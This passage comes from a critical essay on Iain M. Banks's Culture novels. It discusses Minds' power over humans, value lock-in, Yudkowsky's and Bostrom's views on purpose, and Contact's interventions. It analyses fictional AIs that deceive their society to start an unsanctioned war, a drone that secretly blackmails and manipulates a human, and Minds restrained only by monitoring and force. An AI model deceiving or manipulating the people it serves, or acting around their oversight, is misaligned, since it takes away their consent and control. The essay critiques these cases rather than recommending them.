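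The conspirators deceived everyone else out of concern for the Affront's victims, which makes the episode more troubling than a story about a mad computer. The Culture had voted on the Idiran War, but here a few Minds tried to start a war without asking anyone. The critic David Pattie, whom Fetlińska quotes, says the Minds play out the main plot over the humans' heads. Disagreement among the Minds is a useful safeguard in the novel, but human citizens have no way to trigger it.

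The Sleeper Service shows a gentler version of the same problem. In return for its help, it demands that a man called Genar-Hofoen come aboard to meet his former lover, Dajeil. He was unfaithful to her, and she has lived in retreat on the ship for the forty years since. The ship had allowed the affair to develop, blames itself for what followed and longs to reconcile them. When Dajeil says that she doesn't want to see him, the ship's human-shaped avatar protests that it has brought him all this way just for her. The ship also arranges its sleeping passengers into enormous battle scenes and copies of famous paintings, though it always asks permission first. It obviously cares about people, but it keeps meddling in their lives.

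### Why the Minds do not keep getting smarter

If AIs can design better AIs, those should be able to design even better ones, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Over nine thousand years, this should have made the Minds far more advanced than anything a novelist could describe, yet they are still recognisable characters who enjoy gossip and jokes.

Sublimation offers a way around the problem, because the most advanced civilisations tend to leave the physical universe. Banks told Roberts that those who Sublime leave the universe of matter and become pure energy, in the compressed dimensions that string theory describes. He insisted that this was still materialist and had nothing to do with religion. The Culture has put off Subliming, at least for now, because it considers it ultimately selfish and would rather stay and improve the physical universe. Banks returned to the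 subject in *The Hydrogen Sonata*, which GamesRadar's *Iain M Banks Interview* introduces as the tale of a civilisation about to Sublime.

Yudkowsky objected to Sublimation in the discussion under his essay *Amputation of Destiny*, which is mainly a complaint that the Minds overshadow the humans. He had reread *Consider Phlebas* and found neither the word "Sublimed" nor any hint that a civilisation might deliberately refuse to make itself vastly more intelligent. In that book the Culture improves its technology as fast as it can to win the Idiran War, and has even built a prototype Mind that can do things the Culture had thought impossible. Yudkowsky asked why neither side made a great leap in intelligence if it was so easy. He thinks Banks added Sublimation later and so made the early books nonsensical, and he refuses to accept *Excession* as part of the series.

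Another reader replied that Subliming doesn't help anybody win a war, because those who do it stop caring about this universe. This is a fair answer about Subliming itself, but it doesn't cover the stages of self-improvement before it. A Mind ten times as clever as the enemy's machines, and still interested in winning, would have been very useful to the Culture. A third reader called Sublimation "a big literary dodge" of self-improvement. Someone else agreed but excused it because Banks had only a human brain with which to imagine a superintelligence.

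That is a good excuse for a novelist, but it means we can't learn from the Culture books whether a kind machine would stay kind as it became more intelligent. Banks's Minds stay at roughly one level of intelligence, and beings that go far beyond it usually disappear.

### The Culture as a dystopia

The refusal to Sublime looks more sinister to boristhebrave, whose essay deliberately interprets the novels against their obvious meaning, an approach called "oppositional reading". Most of the books follow members of the Culture, so boristhebrave distrusts these characters' general claims about their society unless events in the story confirm them.

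On this reading, somebody has engineered the citizens, who are strangely alike for such an enormous population. Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games*, counts as an oddity because he is competitive and not very interested in other people, but he still shares nearly all the Culture's values. The essay suggests that the Minds made the citizens alike through genetic changes, or possibly superhumanly subtle propaganda.

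Banks gives some support to both explanations. He says in the 1994 essay that virtually everyone in the Culture carries the results of genetic manipulation in every cell. Jacobs describes in The New Atlantis how a drone notices Gurgeh's personality changing when he almost always speaks a foreign language instead of Marain, the language the Minds invented. Jacobs also observes that the Minds misjudge other civilisations surprisingly often. He suspects they predict people well only when those people speak the Minds' language and use the Minds' drugs.

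But the dystopian essay sometimes overstates its case. It says the Culture apparently has no sociopaths and must recruit an outsider when it needs one, whereas Banks mentions murderers and megalomaniacs and says Contact employs a few antisocial people who have left the Culture. The essay also says the Culture outnumbers present-day Earth by five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 to one, but Banks's figure of thirty trillion people makes the ratio less than 4,000 to one.

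The argument about birth rates is much better. Anyone in the Culture could raise many clones and teach them to do the same. If one citizen raised ten clones, and each of those raised ten more, the fourteenth generation would number 100 trillion, more than three times the population of the Culture. At 25 years per generation, that would take 350 years, about one Culture lifetime. Among trillions of people, somebody would surely try it, so something must prevent it. Social disapproval, such as sarcastic articles, might not be enough. The Minds run the factories and could refuse to help, but that would give them a veto over reproduction that no one voted for.

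The essay is equally bleak about the Minds. Some Minds go rogue, so boristhebrave concludes that the Culture has never solved alignment. The established Minds either can't or won't inspect other Minds before those Minds do harm. They stay in charge through monitoring and superior force. A Mind that disagrees can work out that it would lose a fight, so it behaves or leaves.

According to the essay, the Culture in *Excession* destroys Minds that go rogue. Banks himself describes exile and redesign, which are milder, and the Sleeper Service had left the Culture and kept its ship. The essay's details about this novel also need some caution. After a reader asked about a ship that nobody could find in the books, boristhebrave deleted the line and explained that an AI system had invented the ship during a refresher on the plot.

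From all this, boristhebrave infers value lock-in, a state in which one set of values governs the future and can no longer be changed. On this theory, the founding Minds' values still control the Culture, which would explain why the Minds keep real humans but decline to simulate conscious beings, why they interfere abroad so half-heartedly and why they won't Sublime. But a society can also keep its values for thousands of years because its members still like them. And the Culture has changed. In some periods people lived largely in virtual reality, in others they radically altered their bodies, and the Peace faction broke away over the use of force. These changes suggest that the Culture's values are less rigid than boristhebrave claims, though they don't show that humans could change the Culture in a way that the Minds opposed.

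Another difficulty is that boristhebrave refuses on principle to explain anything by the needs of the plot. The New Atlantis also finds a mismatch between Banks's cheerful statements about the Culture and the hidden cruelties in his stories, but attributes it partly to his decision to write novels about the Culture. A novelist needs conflict, and will write more about a Mind with a secret than about the many that do routine work. We therefore can't estimate how often Minds misbehave from how many do so in the books.

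### Is it reasonable to let the Minds decide?

Some readers accepted much of the dystopian description and still defended the Culture. One replied that a civilisation probably needs some value lock-in to hold together. If anyone may found a cult dedicated to exterminating everyone else, utopia won't last long, and even "live and let live" is a value that many people reject. This is a good argument for fixing a few rules against violence and coercion, but not for fixing everything else the first Minds happened to believe.

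The same reader thought that removing sociopathy from the gene pool would be a benefit, because sociopathy usually makes life worse for those who have it and for the people around them. That may be true, but it matters who chooses which traits to remove. A Mind that could remove sociopathy could also remove stubbornness, which would make the next generation less likely to object.

A third defence is that people may sensibly prefer to let the better decision-maker decide. The reader said that if they had to play chess against Garry Kasparov with their life at stake, they would much rather let Stockfish, a chess program, choose the moves. They also thought that a Culture in which humans had the final say could not have won the Idiran War.

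I would let Stockfish choose my chess moves too, but that decision is unusually easy because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and Stockfish has a long public record of doing it. A Mind also has to decide which goals are worth pursuing, and its intelligence doesn't guarantee that it wants what its citizens want. The conspirators in *Excession* were brilliant Minds, but most of the Culture had never agreed to their war.

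Humans in the Culture are closer to pets than to independent agents, according to boristhebrave. Banks came close to saying so himself when he wrote that humans and drones have a status on starships "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". A well-treated pet may have an excellent life, and many people would give up their independence for one. But a citizen who doubts the local Mind can usually only move to another ship or Orbital run by another Mind.

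## What is left for people to do in the Culture

The Minds do everything important better than people can, which is a problem even for citizens who trust them completely. Banks raised this problem himself in an appendix to *Consider Phlebas*, where he wrote that the Culture could satisfy every desire of its people from within except one, "the urge not to feel useless". Its "sole justification" for such a comfortable life was its good works, Contact's efforts to improve other societies. Yudkowsky, in *Amputation of Destiny*, and Heath both quote this passage and base arguments on it, but reach very different conclusions.

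### Useful at second hand

In his 1994 essay, Banks says that people hate to feel exploited but also hate to feel useless. He considers balancing freedom against the need to contribute one of the most important tasks in running a stable civilisation. He thinks that without Contact, citizens would find a life of only enjoyment "slightly empty". But Contact is a small part of the Culture, and the average citizen rarely meets one of its ships. Most people are therefore only "vicariously useful", in that they can be proud of Contact's work but take no part in it.

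According to the appendix, the machines share the urge to be useful. The essay changes this by largely replacing that urge in AIs with a desire to experience things. So humans suffer from a need that the Culture's machines mostly don't have, even though the Culture has redesigned nearly everything else about the human body.

In an interview with Roberts, Banks compared the Culture at its worst to a lady of the manor who takes a basket of bread to poor villagers. He thought this was still better than nothing, and pointed out that the Culture had not caused the poverty. That is a fair defence of the charity, but it doesn't explain what people in the Culture should do with the rest of their time. Banks said they make art because they enjoy it, not to prove their brilliance, since they know that "almost any Mind could do it better".

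### Horza, Gurgeh and Ziller

Banks gave the harshest version of the complaint to Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas*, a shape-shifter who fights for the Idirans against the Culture without much liking them. Horza tells Balveda, a Culture agent he has captured, that he is on the side of real, fallible, biological life. He says her people are ruled by their machines and are "an evolutionary dead end". In an essay for the magazine Strange Horizons, David Horwich notes that Horza is an odd champion of natural life, since his species was designed long ago as a weapon. Horza is shocked to realise that his obsession with never making a mistake resembles the Culture's wish to remove chance from life.

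Heath takes Horza more seriously. The Idirans are fanatics, but their actions mean something to them, whereas the Culture turns everything into a joke, including the names of its warships. On this reading, Horza says he objects to the machines but really wants a culture that can give life a deeper meaning. That complaint is harder to dismiss, but the Idirans are not a good answer to it, because much of what they find meaningful is conquering other species for God.

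Gurgeh, the famous game player in *The Player of Games*, has the same trouble. He has mastered every game he cares about and finds that "nothing's worth playing for anyway". He observes that people on a backward planet bet on their games, but people in the Culture have nothing to bet with. Another character tells Gurgeh that he enjoys his life but that the Culture can't provide him with enough threats. He accepts a five-year mission to a distant empire, where he discovers abilities he had never needed at home. Yet he did have a reputation to lose in the Culture, and it must have mattered to him a good deal, because he cheats to avoid losing to an adolescent girl, as Jacobs points out in *The New Atlantis*.

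The citizens in *Look to Windward* look for danger on their own Orbital, which is famous for extreme and occasionally lethal sports, such as rafting down a river of lava. Ziller, an irritable alien composer who lives there in exile, mocks them for recreating the danger their society has abolished. The review *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* raises the question of whether these sports differ from a simulation, since the Hub looks after even those who do them for real.

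Ziller is less confident about his own work. In a conversation reproduced in Goodreads' *Look to Windward Quotes*, he asks the Hub why anyone should write a symphony if a Mind can produce one just as good. The Hub answers that the composer gets a feeling of achievement, and that listeners care whether one of their own species wrote the music. It then compares composing to mountaineering, where people who have climbed for days may find that another party has flown to the summit and is having a picnic. The climbers could have flown too if they only wanted the view, but the Hub says "it is the struggle that they crave."

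The Hub's answer works well for climbing mountains, because nobody else needs the climber to reach the summit. It works less well for anything people do for the result. If a doctor learns that a machine would have cured her patient faster, the struggle is no consolation to her or the patient. The Hub has explained how people can enjoy themselves in the Culture, which Banks never doubted, but not how they can be useful.

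### Dying at about four hundred

Humans in the Culture normally live for 350 to 400 years. For about three centuries their bodies are like those of people in their mid-twenties, then they age faster and die. According to Banks, they think death gives shape to life, and consider it bad manners to pretend that death is unnatural. But they don't have to die. Some choose biological immortality, some have their personalities copied into AIs, and others go into storage and ask to be woken when something really different is happening.

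One commenter under *The Great Smoothing Out*, a recent LessWrong essay on cultural variety, concludes that people in the Culture die because they have run out of things to do. Another finds the custom implausible, because most people would put off the decision and go on living. But in Banks's account, citizens age and die unless they choose an alternative, so those who put off the decision will die on schedule. It is also considered good manners to accept death. The custom may therefore show very little about whether people get bored.

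Balveda's death looks more like despair. She goes into storage after her mission and chooses to die a few months after she is revived. But she had served in a war with 851 billion casualties, so her case is weak evidence about citizens who have never left their Orbital.

If a longer life is worth having, the Culture's custom of choosing to die after about 400 years is a great loss. If thirty trillion people each live 400 years, 75 billion die every year, about nine times the present population of Earth. Yudkowsky says he doesn't quite understand why they would choose this. He calls the Culture "low-grade transhumanism". Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits. He also notices that Culture citizens don't seem to get any smarter as they age, and suspects that this has something to do with their choosing to die.

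### The extra lion

Yudkowsky wrote *Amputation of Destiny* in 2008 as part of Fun Theory, his series of essays on what would make a very long and comfortable life worth living. He said he wanted to stop people from rejecting transhumanism, or even life itself, because they couldn't imagine being happy in any future. He chose the Culture because he thought it was the fictional utopia to beat.

He tests it against three principles from the series:

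- **High Challenge:** life should contain difficult things that matter. The Culture has incredibly complicated games, but they have no enduring consequences for the player's life.
- **Complex Novelty:** life should keep offering new things to learn and discover. A Culture citizen's future is too predictable to be curious about.
- **Living By Your Own Strength:** people should achieve things through their own abilities, and those abilities should grow. A citizen who wants something asks a Mind, which helpfully provides it.

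Yudkowsky thinks it is obvious that humans should grow into Minds over time. Banks says that education in the Culture continues until death, so people presumably know a great deal by the age of 300, but they are still no match for a Mind and don't expect to become one. A commenter replied that self-reliance is overrated, since we call a plumber when a tap breaks. But a plumber takes over only one job and leaves us many others to do.

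Yudkowsky's main objection is that the Minds have displaced the Culture's humans as the main characters in their own history. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the great lion in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children go to the magical land of Narnia and fight the White Witch, but Aslan musters the army, leads it and defeats her, so the children make little difference. Yudkowsky calls Narnia a story with "an extra lion" and thinks the plot would make more sense without Aslan.

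He then asks his readers which of two worlds they would prefer. Both have the same technology, lifespan, wealth and freedom, but only one contains Minds. An imaginary critic protests that nobody could remove the Minds and keep what they provide. Yudkowsky replies that the critic has admitted the Minds are a necessary evil. This doesn't quite follow, because someone can depend on a friend and also enjoy the friend's company. Many of Banks's readers would probably miss the Minds more than the humans. One commenter wanted superintelligences nearby for the sake of diversity, and added that he would never be the main character anyway.

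Yudkowsky's argument against relying on good works for meaning is more convincing. People in trouble should be rescued as fast as possible, but if rescuing them is the only point of life, life loses its point once everyone is safe. So life in the Culture should be good enough to need no outside justification, and if it isn't, somebody should change it.

He adds that the Minds could do the good works better and faster, which reduces the humans to "cute little roles". A Mind could make a human truly needed by standing back from a rescue, but it would be leaving the victim in greater danger so that the rescuer could feel important. If it stayed close enough to step in, the victim would be safe and the human would be unnecessary. One commenter pointed out that a few humans in *Consider Phlebas* have such reliable judgement that even the Minds respect it, but that doesn't help the trillions who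 lack this gift.

### Growing up without Minds

Yudkowsky's alternative begins with a superintelligence that is knowably nonsentient: its designers can be sure it has no experiences and isn't a person. It could provide health, safety and wealth without becoming a character in the story. He thinks nobody should create a sentient superintelligence on their own authority, because the decision would be irreversible. Humans would meanwhile become more intelligent at a "eudaimonic" rate, one that suits a flourishing life, and decide later what other minds to create.

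He allows one other solution, which is to give human-level people emotions that don't make them feel overshadowed. A commenter took this further and proposed creating many new people who care little about status, so that everyone now alive could be special in their own community. The new people's admiration would be sincere but manufactured, like the romantic partners the AI creates in Yudkowsky's story *Failed Utopia #4-2*. Creating people to protect other people's self-esteem seems worse than the original problem.

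Another critic, evidently his fellow blogger Robin Hanson, saw little point in essays that only stated Yudkowsky's intuitions, which differed so much from most people's. Yudkowsky answered that when people disagree about basic preferences, they can only describe the images that produce those preferences. That is reasonable, but it means his case is unlikely to persuade readers who don't mind the lion.

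A reader called Zubon raised a practical objection. Among six billion people, somebody will want to grow as fast as possible, and that person will become the first Mind and overshadow everyone else again. Yudkowsky suggested either fencing off people who grow too fast or slowing their experience of time. Suppose Ann gains two points of ability in each year she experiences, and Ben gains one. If a computer runs Ann's mind at half speed, both gain one point per calendar year. Ann still enjoys growing at her own pace, but the rest of the world seems twice as fast to her.

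A later commenter doubted that people would accept this, because they would care how fast they were running and society would split according to who could interact with whom. Ann and Ben, for example, would find it hard to have dinner together. The scheme also requires something powerful enough to control everyone's speed, and Yudkowsky would presumably leave that to the nonsentient machine. People might feel less upstaged by it than by a witty starship, but they would depend on it as completely as Culture citizens depend on their Hub.

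Another commenter argued that humans need the Minds to protect them from each other, because there will always be people who would wreck a good society for their own glory. But a nonsentient machine might protect them just as well. The objection is more troubling for the plan to let humans grow, because a person with the powers of a Mind might still have a human temper.

The same commenter hoped that trade would keep humans useful, because a country can gain from trading with another that is worse at producing everything. Someone else worked through an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. The Mind gives up two gadgets for each widget it makes, while the human gives up only one, so the human should make the widget. Together they can produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. But if the matter and energy that support the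 human could support a second Mind, two Minds could produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. Trade therefore gives humans a job only while something limits the number of Minds. Even then, the human makes only one of the 501 widgets and would probably still feel useless.

### Ordinary people are already outdone

Perhaps Yudkowsky asks for too much. One commenter under *The Great Smoothing Out* doesn't expect to earn even a footnote in history, but still considers his life, from his own perspective, one of the ten most interesting ever. People still play chess although computers beat them. With or without Minds, billions of people could never all be main characters in history, and most manage perfectly well.

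But people can be outdone and still be needed. An average nurse is not the best in the world, yet her patients would be worse off if she stayed at home. In the Culture, a machine would cover her shift and probably do it better.

People in the Culture might still matter to each other as particular people. A child wants its own mother at bedtime, even if a drone tells better stories. Most people in the Culture live in large, loose households with many aunts, uncles and cousins, so they should have many chances to be needed in this way. Banks hardly mentions this as an answer to uselessness, perhaps because family life doesn't suit space opera.

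### Bostrom's solved world

Bostrom (2024) devotes *Deep Utopia* to this problem. He supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, use it well, and reach a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, and he asks what people would then live for.

The philosopher Matthew Hammerton explains Bostrom's central distinction, between shallow and deep redundancy, in a review, *Deep Utopia* (2024). In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs. Bostrom thinks people could cope by developing a leisure culture that teaches them to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. Deep redundancy also removes the reasons for things people do for themselves. Tiny robots could exercise someone's body during sleep, and an AI could edit a new language into their brain, so they would have no practical reason to train or study.

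The Culture is only partway to deep redundancy, in which technology makes even effort outside work unnecessary. Its citizens have little need to work, but they still study and climb mountains. This is partly a matter of fashion, since Banks says their present, more "classical" way of life is probably temporary. A society could reduce deep redundancy by choosing not to use some of its inventions.

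Bostrom offers different answers to people with different standards. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, arranges these answers in *Book Review* by what each person would count as cheating. The table follows his order and adds the closest equivalent in the Culture to each one.

| What a person insists on | What deep utopia could offer | Nearest thing in the Culture |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling happy and fulfilled | Direct changes to the brain | Drug glands |
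| Real objects of enjoyment | Art, scientific truths, a cup of tea | Concerts and travel |
| A chance of failure | Games, sport, climbing Everest unaided | Gurgeh's games, lava rafting |
| Making a difference to someone | A pledge to be sad unless a friend succeeds | Family and friendship |
| A duty that nobody invented for the purpose | Religious ritual, honouring ancestors | Very little |
| Improving many strangers' lives | Probably nothing | Contact, for a few people |

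Bostrom suggests the tea seriously. Great art might eventually stop surprising people, but he thinks the 162,330th cup, drunk on someone's 200th birthday, may be no less valuable than one from a century earlier. The pledge is more contrived, and Alexander calls such solutions "a little gimmicky". Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* mentions a gentler version, in which a friend gives you the "gift of purpose" by needing you personally to do something for them.

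Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you could lift next year, a weightlifting contest would be dull. He prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, "utopia-free zones" where no machine will rescue a climber who falls. Such zones raise the awful question of what to do if the climber changes their mind at the bottom of a crevasse. The Culture seems to allow something similar, since the Hub tells Ziller that some mountaineers risk permanent death.

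A deeper disagreement is over whether a meaningful life has to achieve anything. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, whose theory Hammerton summarises, it must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Deeply redundant people can't do that. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good that already exists. People can spend an evening well at a concert without having written the music, though a whole life in the audience is harder to admire. Hammerton finds Bostrom's view plausible but complains that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals or explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

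Calum Chace, who writes about AI, rejects the premise that problems will run out. In the past every solved problem has revealed several new ones, so he expects a world that is very good and keeps getting slightly better, which the writer Kevin Kelly calls "protopia". He may well be right, but new problems would keep the Minds busy without helping humans, unless humans could solve some of them better than the Minds could.

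### A culture that lives by spreading

Heath reaches the problem of purpose through a theory of how cultures compete. Traditionally, a culture had to help its society survive. People under constant military threat admired courage, and industrial societies prized punctuality. Cultures that did this well made their societies rich or powerful, and other societies copied them. In the Culture, machines do all this practical work, so cultures can compete only on how appealing they are. Heath compares this with a chain letter, which spreads because people pass it on, whether or not it does them any good.

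People in such a society have trouble finding meaning. Work gives most of us a sense of achievement, but Heath thinks a hobby can't, because you could stop and nothing would change. People who can also choose their sex, appearance, skills and moods have nothing fixed on which to base their choices. He says that people in modern societies usually escape this either by embracing a traditional identity or by treating freedom as the highest value and trying to bring it to everyone else. The Culture does the second through Contact, which gives its citizens a purpose and makes other societies more like the Culture. Heath concludes that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself.

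His claim about hobbies is hasty. A tenor joins an amateur choir by choice, but it still matters if he leaves, because the others lose a voice and perhaps a friend.

The claim about reproduction also goes too far. Banks says Contact tries not to turn other civilisations into miniature versions of the Culture, and that the Culture doesn't encourage immigration, because doing so would look like disguised colonialism. Heath would probably call this self-deception, and a character in *Use of Weapons* does say that the Culture wants other people to be like it. But a society that existed only to spread itself would surely welcome immigrants.

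Heath and Yudkowsky disagree about whether good works solve the problem. Heath thinks they do give people a purpose, and that this is why the Culture can't leave its neighbours alone. Jacobs similarly writes in The New Atlantis that "Utopia requires enemies". Yudkowsky thinks such a purpose can't justify the lives that depend on it. They could both be right, since people often find great satisfaction in work that others could do without.

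### Is the Culture boring, or only hard to describe?

The Culture may seem empty partly because any utopia is hard to write about. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports surveying several hundred people about descriptions of ideal societies. No description averaged 4 out of 5 or higher. He thinks utopias tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because a writer has to pick particular ways of life to describe, and alien because readers miss the small things they value about their own world.

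Karnofsky's example is B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, whose characters work four hours a day and have plenty of time for music and tennis. Each detail sounds like an improvement, but Karnofsky can't help picturing fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. In his survey, the world that scored best was one in which everyone is rich and may do as they like. That leaves readers free to imagine a life that suits them but gives them very little to picture. He considers the Culture and *Star Trek* probably the most successful utopias today, and notes that most of the action in both takes place among hostile civilisations.

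If Karnofsky is right, a reader's boredom is weak evidence about how it would feel to live in the Culture. He suspects that our own world would have sounded horrible to most people a thousand years ago. A defender of the Culture, commenting on *The Great Smoothing Out*, argues that Banks keeps ordinary citizens in the background, but that they have gossip, sport and local dramas much like ours. Neither point answers Yudkowsky's complaint, which would stand even if every citizen were having a wonderful time.

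Karnofsky's follow-up, *Visualizing Utopia*, offers a way around the difficulty. According to a LessWrong user's summary in *icely's Shortform*, it describes a spectrum of utopias, from today's world with a few specific changes to something radically different. The same method helps show where people start to disagree about the Culture. Most would be glad to get rid of disease, and many would happily abolish compulsory work, but the disagreement starts when nobody needs anyone else's help.

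*The Great Smoothing Out* grew out of an argument with Max Harms, a novelist and AI safety researcher who thinks the Culture is far from a perfect utopia. He objects that its people are too alike and have no meaningful way to honour their ancestors or traditions. The essay eventually agrees that the Culture is too homogeneous. It draws on a draft by the philosopher Will MacAskill about the "saturation view", which holds that variety among minds and experiences is valuable in itself, so thirty trillion similar lives are worth much less than thirty trillion different ones. A commenter suggests that each of the Culture's great ships could contain a completely different world, with invented competitions or simulated magic and games that last for decades.

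The Culture is more varied than these critics allow if we count its gaming Orbitals and the communities left over from eras when altered bodies were common. But Banks's main characters rarely live in such places, and he never suggests that these places are typical.

Another commenter has two theories about why the citizens are so unambitious. One is value lock-in, much as boristhebrave argued. The other is that the builders made the Minds too corrigible, or too willing to defer to the people they serve, so the Minds give citizens what they ask for and never persuade them to want more. The Minds would be less to blame under the second theory, but it fits badly with the Minds who conspire in *Excession*.

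The essay's example is Yuri, an imaginary girl whose grandmother was a shrine maiden in a small Japanese town. Yuri's sister isn't interested, so the shrine's traditions will die unless Yuri learns them. Some commenters thought that if free and immortal people with unlimited resources don't want to keep up a folk dance, nobody should make them. Others replied that a dance needs enough people at the same time, so it may disappear even though many would have liked to join. Someone then proposed that a Mind could find and invite the thousand people most likely to be interested. This would be a good use of a Mind. It would also give the dancers a way to be needed, which lava rafting can't, because a dance that requires twelve people depends on every one of them if only twelve want to learn it.

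## How the Culture interferes with other societies

If good works justify life in the Culture, it matters whether those works help people. Banks wanted statistics to prove that they do, even when the Culture interfered in other societies without permission. He told Roberts that it was not enough for the Culture to assert that it was generally doing the right thing.

### Contact and Special Circumstances

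Contact is the Culture's exploration and diplomatic service. Its ships find other civilisations, study them (often in secret) and estimate how they are likely to develop. Contact then either leaves a society alone or tries to steer it. In a passage from the appendix to *Consider Phlebas* that Damnjanović quotes, Banks writes that Contact interferes, openly or covertly, when it judges that the circumstances justify it. Banks mentions no outside body that checks this judgement.

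Special Circumstances, a small and secretive branch of Contact, does the covert work. *A Political History of the Future* (2018), a review of the series, describes methods ranging from gentle nudges towards better government to coups and civil wars. The narrator of Banks's short story "A Gift from the Culture", who has left the Culture, complains that Contact, in following its morality, sometimes started wars and assassinated people, though it was meant to stop others from doing so.

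The Culture produces few warriors, so Special Circumstances hires outsiders such as the soldier Zakalwe. It also borrows citizens who have unusual skills and places agents close to rulers. In *Inversions*, a doctor treats a king and gradually influences how he governs. In another country, a bodyguard who seems to come from the same civilisation protects his master but doesn't try to change anything. Sci Phi Journal calls the doctor's approach the "Theory of Beneficial Intervention" and credits her with sowing the seeds of peace and scientific progress. An assassin kills the bodyguard's master despite his protection. Banks chose both outcomes, so the contrast between them isn't evidence that intervention works.

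The international relations scholar Chris Brown notes in *Chris Brown on The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) that the Culture has no Prime Directive, the rule in *Star Trek* against interfering with alien civilisations. Banks gave another interviewer almost the opposite rule, "when in doubt, intervene". He also wanted proof, which is consistent with that rule only if the proof is about the average result of many interventions and the doubt is about the next one.

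### The empire that ran on a game

In *The Player of Games*, Banks describes an apparently successful intervention in the Empire of Azad from start to finish. The empire lies in the Small Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near ours, about two years' travel from the home of Gurgeh, the bored game player. In *The State at Play*, Horová (2022) gives a careful account of how the empire works. Its people have three sexes. The apices, who have both male and female reproductive organs, hold power. Males serve mainly as soldiers and servants, and females are treated as possessions.

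The empire assigns rank through an enormously complicated game, also called Azad, which means "machine" or "system". About 12,000 players enter the main tournament every six years. They build up their forces in card and dice games, then fight on three boards large enough to walk on: the Board of Origin, the Board of Form and the Board of Becoming. Players may ally against an opponent and may bet parts of their bodies. The winner becomes emperor, and the other players' results help determine their careers.

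Azadians believe the game models life so precisely that its winner deserves to rule. Anyone may enter the tournament in theory, but the elite restrict the education that a good player needs and fix matches when they have to, so power mostly stays with the people who already have it.

After Special Circumstances asks Gurgeh about a long journey, he cheats in a match. Mawhrin-Skel, a bad-tempered drone, offers to help him get a kind of perfect win that nobody in the Culture has achieved. He accepts but falls short. The drone, which claims that Special Circumstances expelled it for its unstable personality, has recorded everything. It threatens to expose him unless he takes the mission and gets it readmitted.

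Gurgeh learns the game from a ship during the voyage. Another drone, Flere-Imsaho, goes with him as his minder. He astonishes the Azadians by continuing to win, and they try bribery, blackmail and murder to stop him. In one match, he and a senior judge agree that the loser will be castrated without anaesthetic. Before the match ends, Flere-Imsaho takes Gurgeh through the violent streets of the capital and shows him secret television channels on which the elite watch people being tortured and killed. Gurgeh goes back and beats the judge without further qualms. Special Circumstances had planned the excursion to manipulate him into playing harder, but what he saw was real.

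The authorities then persuade Gurgeh to say in an interview that the game is too much for him. They broadcast fake matches while he keeps playing in private. The final takes place on a planet where a wall of fire regularly sweeps across the land. As Jacobs notes in The New Atlantis, Gurgeh arranges his pieces like the Culture, with authority spread widely among them. The emperor, Nicosar, plays like his empire. The night before they finish, Flere-Imsaho tells Nicosar that if he loses, the Culture will take over the empire by force.

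Nicosar knows he is beaten. He sets the building alight, orders his guards to kill everyone there and attacks Gurgeh. He dies when a shot from his own weapon bounces off the protective field of the drone Flere-Imsaho, which refuses to tell Gurgeh whether this was an accident. Back home, Gurgeh asks what the Culture did about the empire afterwards and learns that the empire "fell apart all on its own". In the last lines, the narrator admits that it is Flere-Imsaho and that it was also Mawhrin-Skel. A Culture agent therefore set up the cheating and the blackmail, and Gurgeh never finds out.

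The authorities hid Gurgeh's later matches, so the empire can't have fallen because its people saw a foreigner win their sacred game. The Culture's plan seems to have depended on making Emperor Nicosar abandon the rules himself, and he killed much of the ruling class when he did. Early in the book, a drone who once worked for Special Circumstances warns Gurgeh that its Minds are "gamblers, too, and used to winning". This plan was a gamble because a calmer emperor could have conceded in private, announced a victory and called the Culture's bluff.

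Horová asks whether the intervention really helped the Azadians, and Banks doesn't say. The torturers in the audience died, which is hard to regret, but an empire that loses its government overnight may easily fall into civil war. The Culture "didn't even bother" to go in, so there is no sign that it helped anyone rebuild. Banks's own standard is statistical proof, but he gives no outcome for his best example of success.

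### When the forecast is wrong

In *Look to Windward*, the Culture's interference ends in disaster. The Chelgrians evolved from fierce predators and live under a strict caste system. Contact decided that the castes were blocking their development and secretly encouraged a movement for equality. According to The New Atlantis, billions of Chelgrians died in the civil war that followed, and the Culture then confessed its part. The Independent's *Fun, feeling and fantasy at the Culture club* calls the intervention "well-intentioned", and nobody in the novel seriously disputes this. Ziller, a Chelgrian who had opposed the castes himself, lives in exile in the Culture, whose meddling led to the war.

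Some Chelgrians want revenge. They send Quilan, a soldier whose wife died in the war, to Ziller's Orbital. Officially he is there to bring Ziller home, but his real task is to destroy the Hub and kill billions of the people who depend on it. The plot fails. The Culture then sends an assassin, who kills one of the Chelgrians involved with extraordinary cruelty. Jacobs can't see the reason for the cruelty, since nobody else is there to be terrified by it. The Culture may expect word to get out, in which case it is using a method it would condemn in the Azadians.

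Roberts asked Banks whether this war showed that the statistical approach was fundamentally flawed. Banks said no, and that nobody gets it right every time, even with good statistics and good intentions. But the Culture admitted its mistake, added the lesson to its statistics, and intervened more cautiously afterward. He also stressed how guilty the Culture felt and that the disaster was nearly unique.

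The Culture learns from its mistakes as an insurer or a hospital does, which is better than not learning. But the Chelgrians suffered from the mistake, and other societies will benefit from the lesson. Unlike patients who join a medical trial, the Chelgrians had no chance to agree to the risk.

Special Circumstances can misjudge individuals too. In *Use of Weapons*, its agent Diziet Sma needs Zakalwe, who has fought in many such interventions, to bring an elderly politician out of retirement and so prevent a war across a star cluster. In return, he wants to see Livueta, whom he calls his sister. Alternate chapters go backwards through his earlier campaigns towards his youth.

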